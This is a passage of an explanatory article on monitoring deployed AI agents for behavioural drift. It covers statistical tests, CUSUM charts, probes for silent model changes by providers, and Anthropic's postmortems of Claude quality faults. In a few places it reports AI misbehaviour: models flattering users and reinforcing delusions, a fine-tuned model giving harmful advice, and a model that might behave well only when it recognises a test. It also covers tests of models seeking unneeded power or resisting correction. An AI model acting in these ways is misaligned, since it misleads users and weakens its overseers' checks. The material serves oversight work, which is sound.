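z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the rate in both samples combined. A value beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. One day at 8% and one at 9% give z = 0.8, which is unremarkable. A week at each rate gives 2.1.

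Durations and token counts need a test that compares whole distributions, because their spread can increase while their average stays the same. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on features of a model's text. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|. For the agent that shifted from mostly three tool calls to mostly four, D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

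A permutation test works with almost any measure of difference. The operator calculates the difference S between the two periods, pools their conversations, shuffles the labels "before" and "after", and calculates the difference again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with a difference of at least S) / B.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, p = 0.012. To keep a change in requests from affecting the result, the operator can shuffle labels only within each task type. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to test which of several equivalent tools a model prefers, shuffling within each of 20 situations.

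Replies are harder to compare because they are text. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings using a function κ that is high when two embeddings are close, such as κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). In the form given in *MMD-Flagger* (2025), it is

MMD² = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)],

where a and a′ are random replies from the first period and b and b′ from the second. If average similarity is 0.60 within March, 0.62 within April and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. If the distributions are the same, the true value is 0. A permutation test shows how far above 0 the estimate would rise by chance.

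The choice of κ determines what counts as a difference. AgentProv sets κ to 1 if two calls come from the same situation and use the same tool, and to 0 otherwise. MMD² then reduces to the sum of squared differences in how often the model picks each tool. If κ compared embeddings of replies instead, a new greeting at the top of every message could produce a large MMD even if every refund decision stayed the same.

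The same calculation works on requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a window of incoming queries with normal traffic to catch people copying a model through queries that each look plausible. If a shop's requests pass this test but its replies fail, a change in the agent is the more likely explanation. If both fail, the operator has to go back to comparing earlier and later replies to similar requests.

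### Comparing a period with itself

Before trusting any of these tests, an operator should run it on a case where nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, put the same questions twice to each of 40 model set-ups. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, or 5%, the rate expected by chance.

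For the shop, the simplest null comparison is to split one week's conversations randomly into halves and test one against the other. Over many splits, a test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. This check is too lenient by itself, because both halves contain the same days, promotions and outages. The operator should also compare pairs of whole weeks in which nobody changed the agent. If the test finds a difference in 5% of the random splits but 30% of the week pairs, it isn't accounting for ordinary variation between weeks.

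A monitor that raises no alarm in a few unchanged periods may still have a high false alarm rate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gives the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate after n unchanged periods without an alarm as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 78% for two periods and 22% for 12. It takes 59 periods to fall below 5%, which is more than a year if each period is a week.

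A null comparison also shows how small a change the test could detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a two-sided 5% test catches 80% of the time. When one week is compared with another, at 7,000 conversations per week, this is 1.3 percentage points, so a result of "no significant change" is compatible with a rise from 8% to 9%. Using four weeks on each side would lower the minimum to 0.64 points.

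### Adding up small daily differences

Waiting eight weeks is slow, and an operator doesn't know in advance when a change will happen. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates every day. First convert the day's rate xₜ to standard deviations from the baseline, zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ. Then calculate

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

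and raise an alarm when Sₜ passes a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum down each day, so ordinary ups and downs tend to cancel, and the floor at zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, recommends setting k to half the shift that matters. With k = 0.5 the chart is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, here 0.86 points.

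The table follows eight invented days after the handoff rate has risen to 9%, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Handoffs | zₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 97 | 1.98 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 88 | 0.93 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 81 | 0.12 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 99 | 2.21 | 4.34 |
| 7 | 84 | 0.47 | 4.31 |
| 8 | 94 | 1.63 | 5.44 |

The chart signals on day 8. The simpler alternative is a daily limit of 10.6%, three standard deviations above the baseline, and none of these days comes near it.

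Eight days is also roughly the average delay. Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas gives, puts the average number of days before an alarm at

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

With no change, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give an average of 938 days between false alarms. The same calculation gives the average delay after a change if k is replaced with (k − δ)/λ and h with h/λ, where δ is the shift in baseline standard deviations and λ is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old. Here δ = 1.17 and λ = 1.05, so the average delay is 8.1 days. A day at the new rate has about a 4% chance of exceeding the daily limit of 10.6%, so that limit takes an average of 24 days to detect the change.

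| Method | Average days to detect a rise to 9% | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit at three standard deviations | 24 | 741 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 8 | 938 |

The cumulative sum is three times as fast here and gives fewer false alarms, but its advantage is in small, lasting shifts. If the rate jumped to 12%, the daily limit would usually catch it on the first day and the cumulative sum on the second. Many practitioners therefore run both, according to Bourazas. To catch falls as well as rises, an operator adds a mirror-image sum, which doubles the false alarms. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, by the statistical software maker JMP, gives an average of 465 days between false alarms for this two-sided version, compared with 370 for a two-sided daily limit.

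### When the days are not independent

These figures depend on the assumptions that each day's result is independent of the last, the baseline is exactly right and daily rates follow a normal distribution. A three-day outage, or a promotion that brings in confused customers for a week, breaks the first assumption. Bourazas reports that a cumulative sum designed to produce a false alarm every 200 days produces one every 38 days if half of each day's departure from the average carries over to the next.

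Conversations within a day may not be independent either. A broken payment system affects hundreds of them at once, so the true daily standard deviation may be 1.2 points rather than the 0.86 that the formula gives. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the time between false alarms under Siegmund's approximation falls from 938 days to about 99. For the daily limit, it falls from 741 days to about 62.

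The operator can avoid much of this by measuring how much the daily rate varied in the past instead of relying on the formula. For patterns over time, the standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's rate from the weekday and the previous day's rate, then apply the cumulative sum to the prediction errors.

### Choosing the baseline

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline, which is short for a cumulative sum. The average of 14 days has a standard error of 0.27 daily standard deviations. The estimated baseline can easily be too low by that much, and false alarms then come about every 127 days instead of every 938. With 28 days of data, a baseline that is one standard error too low produces a false alarm about every 214 days. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) also reports more false alarms than intended in practice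 after a short calibration period.

A limit tuned on one agent may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on monitoring clinical risk models, recommends no default limit. It advises choosing an acceptable false alarm rate first, calibrating on data from the monitored population, and recalibrating when that population changes.

The harder decision is when to update the baseline. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous, and suggests rolling windows, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But a rolling baseline can absorb the slow drift it should catch. If handoffs rise by 0.01 percentage points a day and the baseline is the average of the previous 28 days, the baseline trails the current rate by about two weeks. The gap stays near 0.15 points, or a sixth of a daily standard deviation, which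 is less than the allowance of k = 0.5. After a year the handoff rate has risen from 8% to nearly 12%, but on a typical day the comparison still looks normal. A sensible compromise is to keep a second, fixed baseline from a period that staff have reviewed, and to replace it only when someone decides that the new behaviour is acceptable.

A baseline is also useless if the decline has already begun when it is set. Şenol tested three models on 100-turn conversations that required them to track quantities such as stock levels. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. A monitor that used the first 30 turns as its baseline would have treated the decline as normal. The baseline for drift within a long session has to come from other sessions or from a version of the task without the accumulated history.

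### Many looks and many metrics

An operator who tests an unchanged agent every day at the 5% significance level can expect a false alarm every 20 days on average, and has a 79% chance of at least one in a month if the tests are independent. The run lengths above account for daily checking, which is one reason to prefer them to p-values for continuous monitoring.

With ordinary tests, the usual correction divides the 5% among all the looks, at a price in sensitivity. Şenol works this out for a monitor that tracks accuracy over the last 20 turns of a conversation, starting from 80%. If n is the number of answers in the window, the smallest drop it can detect is

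δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, and z₁₋α and z_β set the false alarm and detection rates. For one look with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest drop is 24 points. Spreading the 5% over 67 looks raises it to 38. Pooling 18 conversations at the same turn brings it back down to 9, which is a strong argument for monitoring across sessions.

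Tracking more metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking more often does. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes 12 measures, including the similarity of replies and the order of tool calls. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and 12 of the cumulative sums above would together produce one about every 78 days. Real metrics are correlated, so false alarms would be somewhat less frequent.

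*Agent Drift* combines its measures into a single index, which avoids multiple tests but can hide a change that affects only one measure. In Kaplan's preliminary run, for example, an overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour did not change, although two of the dimensions had clearly shifted. It is probably better to choose two or three primary metrics in advance, give them most of the false alarm budget, and use the other metrics to investigate after an alarm.

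### A real change may be an improvement

With enough data, trivial changes become statistically significant. If an operator compares two quarters of 90,000 conversations each, a difference of 0.25 points is significant at the 5% level. The operator should therefore look at the size of a change as well as its p-value, and then at what the agent is doing differently.

Suppose the extra handoffs turn out to be refunds above the shop's £50 limit, which the agent used to pay without permission. The rise to 9% is then the result of a repair. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, makes this point about a simple measure of drift between two versions of a system:

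D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a handoff. If 14 of 200 stored requests now end differently, D is 7%, and an engineer can read those 14 to decide whether the new outcomes are better. The measure misses any change within an outcome type, such as an approved refund of £120 where the old version approved £60.

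## Has the model behind the agent changed?

Most operators rent their model from a provider, who can change it without telling them. If handoffs rise while the mix of requests stays the same, the cause could be a change to the shop's prompt, one of its tools, or the provider's model. These causes are hard to separate using real conversations because customers rarely send exactly the same request twice. Some operators therefore add probes, fixed test inputs that they send to the model repeatedly. Since the inputs never change, a lasting shift in the replies suggests a change in the model or the system that serves it.

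An unchanged model name is weak evidence that the model itself is unchanged. Providers use aliases, which they can redirect to a newer version, and snapshots, which are meant to identify one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. Five documented how to pin an application to a snapshot, and two published which snapshots their aliases currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents.

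Pinning a snapshot helps, but the provider can still change the hardware, the software or the hidden instructions around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of a model's bias twice under one fixed name, so a trace would have shown no change of model. One component halved and another stayed exactly the same.

### The same questions, three months apart

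Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version skipped the reasoning.

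Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper's first version, disputed that conclusion. The first version had used only prime numbers, so the reply added a test of 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. Neither model was checking the divisors; the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

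Chen and colleagues' 1,000 questions include 500 composites, and the March model did well on them. But they drew the composites at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them much easier than the ones in the reply. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the size of the fall in accuracy depended heavily on the choice of numbers. A shop could make the same mistake with its own probes. If every stored claim deserves a refund, a model that starts approving everything will appear to have improved.

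### Reading the probabilities

Asking hundreds of questions several times a day is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues cite a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method, log-probability tracking, costs far less. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible next token, and some providers return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They contain more information than the reply, which shows only the token the model picked.

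The method works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same in a later period.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period, to get aᵢ for the first and bᵢ for the second. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Calculate the average distance over all n tokens seen, S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, and find its p-value with a permutation test.

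Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 in March and −0.45, −1.38 and −3.13 in April. The mean absolute change is S = (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.13)/3 = 0.10. The likeliest token's probability has fallen from about 67% to 64%, which would be hard to notice from a few replies. Averaging over identical requests smooths out the variation between them.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" could reveal a change in how it handles refunds. Most modifications, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples), alter weights throughout the network, so they affect replies to unrelated prompts too. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about one percentage point better than "x".

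Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to eight billion parameters. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. Each test compared ten replies per prompt from the original with ten from the altered version.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
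| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume that each prompt is sent once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, so collecting ten replies after a change would take ten hours. The 95% confidence intervals of the first two AUROCs overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is very large. Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to small changes, and reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected a change only when about one weight in 16 was removed, and the text comparison only when about half were. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less at each step.

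### Suspected changes on live services

The team then sent the same probe every hour for more than four months to 189 live endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and flagged a suspected change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, though users might expect such models to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

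Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The strict limits probably kept false alarms down, but they also made the test much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory. An average shift of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has been multiplied or divided by about 2.7, so a single step of fine-tuning would probably have gone unnoticed.

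### Inputs on which two tokens nearly tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the text of replies, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their method looks for inputs on which the model's two top-scoring tokens nearly tie.

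At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model has a large effect on such an input. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by Δ, and the other tokens are negligible, the model picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

where T is the temperature. The table shows what happens to p when a modification widens the gap by 0.05.

| Gap before and after | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
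|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 (a tie) | 50% to 51% | 50% to 99% |
| 2 to 2.05 (a clear leader) | 88% to 89% | 100% to 100% |

Detecting the change in the tie would take thousands of replies at temperature 1 but only a handful at 0.01, because at 0.01 the change turns an even chance into a near certainty. If one option was already clearly ahead, the change can't be detected at the low temperature.

The general formula in the paper, applied to two tokens, gives each reply a squared signal-to-noise ratio of

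p(1 − p)(δ/T)²,

where δ is the small change in the gap. With a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches 0. With a clear leader, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to 0.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but near-ties are common in practice because the computer rounds the scores and the serving system adds noise. To find them, the team sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those whose first token varied. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 live endpoints. A near-tie in one model is almost no evidence of a near-tie in another, so an operator who switches models has to search again.

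For monitoring, the team recorded 50 replies to each of five near-tie prompts, then collected three more replies to each every day. They compared the new replies with the original 50 using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are token i's shares of the old and new replies. A prompt that goes from an even split between two tokens to always giving the same one scores 0.5. An unchanged prompt with an even split also scores 0.5 a quarter of the time, because its three daily replies happen to match. The team therefore averaged the distances for the five prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

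This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text-only method in the comparison reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

The method found eight lasting changes on 53 live endpoints in 23 days. One matched provider Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two others may reflect a similar switch between versions of DeepSeek's model. This is better evidence than the log-probability study provided, but five of the eight have no explanation, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed.

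The method also requires access to the first token the model produces. If a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, that token is not visible. This happened on two of the 131 endpoints and could be a serious limitation for agents that rely on reasoning models.

### What an alarm leaves open

These tests detect almost any change, including many that no customer would notice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends every endpoint the same set of prompts, about 800 short requests per check, and compares embeddings of the replies. When the team changed the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it, the monitor raised an alarm at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a model served by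 the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a shop using the model to decide refunds would have had no reason to act unless those decisions had also changed.

A change in settings can look like a change of model too. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compared resold access to a model with the official service. They asked for simple choices, such as a number or a colour, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Across 240 pairs of models, the test usually detected a substitution with 250 requests, for less than five cents. For some models, however, it also raised an alarm when only the system prompt or another setting differed, so the replies alone can't show whether the model or a setting has changed.

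Unlike a baseline of past behaviour, comparison with an official service can expose a model that was wrong from the start. *KBF* (2026) excludes methods based on past behaviour from its tests because resellers change their systems too often for the past to serve as a baseline.

An inexpensive way to combine these methods is to run a sensitive probe every hour and follow up each alarm with a larger set of stored tasks. For the shop, these might be 200 refund claims with known correct decisions. Running the set twice on an unchanged agent gives a baseline for how much its decisions normally vary. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found that 2.8% and 7.0% of answers differed when they asked the same version the same questions again. If 5% of the shop's decisions differ between two runs on the same day and 20% differ after an alarm, the change has affected the agent's work. Checking the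 decisions against the known answers then shows whether they got better or worse. Probes sent straight to the model can't reveal a fault in the shop's own harness, so the stored claims should also go through the complete agent.

Operators should read their contracts before starting. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

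### One name, two different models of conduct

Some changes clearly matter. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users who show signs of mania or conspiratorial thinking. A language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded the replies for negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help.

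The team tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an earlier project that used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but by October positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar factor. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, rated positive behaviour about 2.6 times as strong as negative.

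Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and two different teams collected the data. But the results for an older model, "chatgpt-4o-latest", were about the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 name points to the snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI could change the model behind the name. An operator who built a customer service agent on that name in August could have found its manner very different by October without having changed any code.

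### Measuring a shift in disposition

Kirgis and colleagues could see a reversal with little statistical analysis, but detecting smaller shifts requires a test whose precision is known. Kaplan built one for what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, checks whether the model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. A second set of the same size checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

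Kaplan tested whether the instrument responds to real shifts by creating shifts of known strength. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, to cancel out the effects of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on the first set of questions.

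| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (has no reasoning mode) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful advice made up 90% of its training answers. The test could detect a shift of about 3 points in this mode, so low sensitivity doesn't explain the lack of a visible effect at 75%. Yet the same weights scored 30 points lower when Kaplan switched reasoning off. On medical questions not seen in training, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

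A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75% level, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not producing misaligned reasoning and then an aligned answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence. Reasoning also raised the scores of the models trained on correct advice, which left less room for differences to show, but this can't explain a 30-point gap.

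Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A refund agent could pass every test with reasoning on, then behave differently after someone turns it off to speed up replies. The provider can also affect when a model reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that this had changed for a model whose fixed name stayed the same. Operators should therefore run their probes with the agent's actual settings and again with reasoning off.

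In Kaplan's error analysis, the classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier, although halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. The questions also need to be hard enough for the results to change. If the agent already gets 97% of the shop's stored claims right, adding borderline claims will reveal more than adding another hundred easy ones.

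The instrument has been tried on only two small models, with shifts that Kaplan induced. He did not test closed models or providers' own updates. Readings of the same model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest shift he could detect with reasoning on. The questions also looked like tests. Two other models rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every question.

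## What has drift looked like in agents in use, and who noticed it?

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints had become more frequent by late August, so Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that serve the model.

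### Three server faults in 2025

The longest-lasting fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

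About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to keep a user on the same server. Someone whose first request was misrouted could get poor answers for the rest of the conversation, while a colleague might notice nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms by September 16.

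On August 25, Anthropic also introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

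The remaining fault came from new code for choosing each token, which Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (its account gives both dates). TPU servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and in some configurations it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

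Anthropic confirmed this fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on September 4. It also rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault on that model. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic either TPU fault affected.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Users' descriptions of specific changes, and patterns across different kinds of use, then helped engineers isolate the faults.

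### Three product changes in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions. This time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API, through which other developers use the models, was unaffected, so probes sent directly to the model would not have detected the decline.

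| Change | In effect | Affected | Results of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | No problem found |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No decline in several weeks of tests |

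Anthropic does not give the percentage of traffic that each change affected.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, so anyone tracking how many people changed the default would have thought users were content. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

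Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made earlier edits. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it on every turn from then on. Users reported that the model was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

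The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code together with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

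The length instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least 2.1 percentage points. If Anthropic's 3% means three percentage points, catching the drop 80% of the time would take about four runs of each version.

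Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

### One user's own monitoring

Some users analysed their own logs. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files. The main measure was the number of files the agent read for each file it edited, which can be calculated from tool names alone.

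| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

LeadDev reported a widely circulated analysis with the same finding, which it attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD.

The change is large, but Anthropic's three product changes can't explain all of it. Weekly reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 5.2 within the supposedly good period, before the first product change on March 4. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different work could need less reading. Comparing the same kind of task within one project would have removed some of this doubt.

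Benvanik blamed reduced reasoning, partly because the reasoning text disappeared from the session files in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change only hid the reasoning from the screen and did not affect how much the model reasoned.

Cherny used Anthropic's own telemetry to answer a different complaint. He read five transcripts in which the agent had invented facts such as a software version. He said every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns with invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Five transcripts are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that operators should record the number of reasoning tokens per turn, where the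 provider supplies it.

### Signals that might have shown the faults sooner

Anthropic's accounts don't list everything the company was monitoring, but judging from the faults themselves, the deletion bug should have been the easiest to find. A cache lets the provider reuse its work on earlier text, and each deletion changed that text, so request after request missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. In a normal session, the first request after a long break misses the cache and later ones mostly hit it. A chart of cache misses on the second and later requests after a break, split by software version, would probably have shown a jump soon after March 26.

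Detecting stray characters requires checking the text of replies. A few lines of code can flag a reply that contains Thai or Chinese script when the conversation so far contains none. Translations and foreign names would cause some false alarms, but a sudden rise in flagged replies on one type of server would stand out. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

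Misrouted requests are much easier to detect when results are split by server. Suppose that 5% of correctly routed requests fail and 10% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to only 5.04%, and an operator would need about 4.7 million requests in each period to detect the increase 80% of the time. Comparing misrouted requests with the others would take only about 185 misrouted requests, or about 23,000 requests in total. Only the provider can make this comparison, because customers don't know which server answered them, but a customer could still notice that bad replies clustered in certain sessions.

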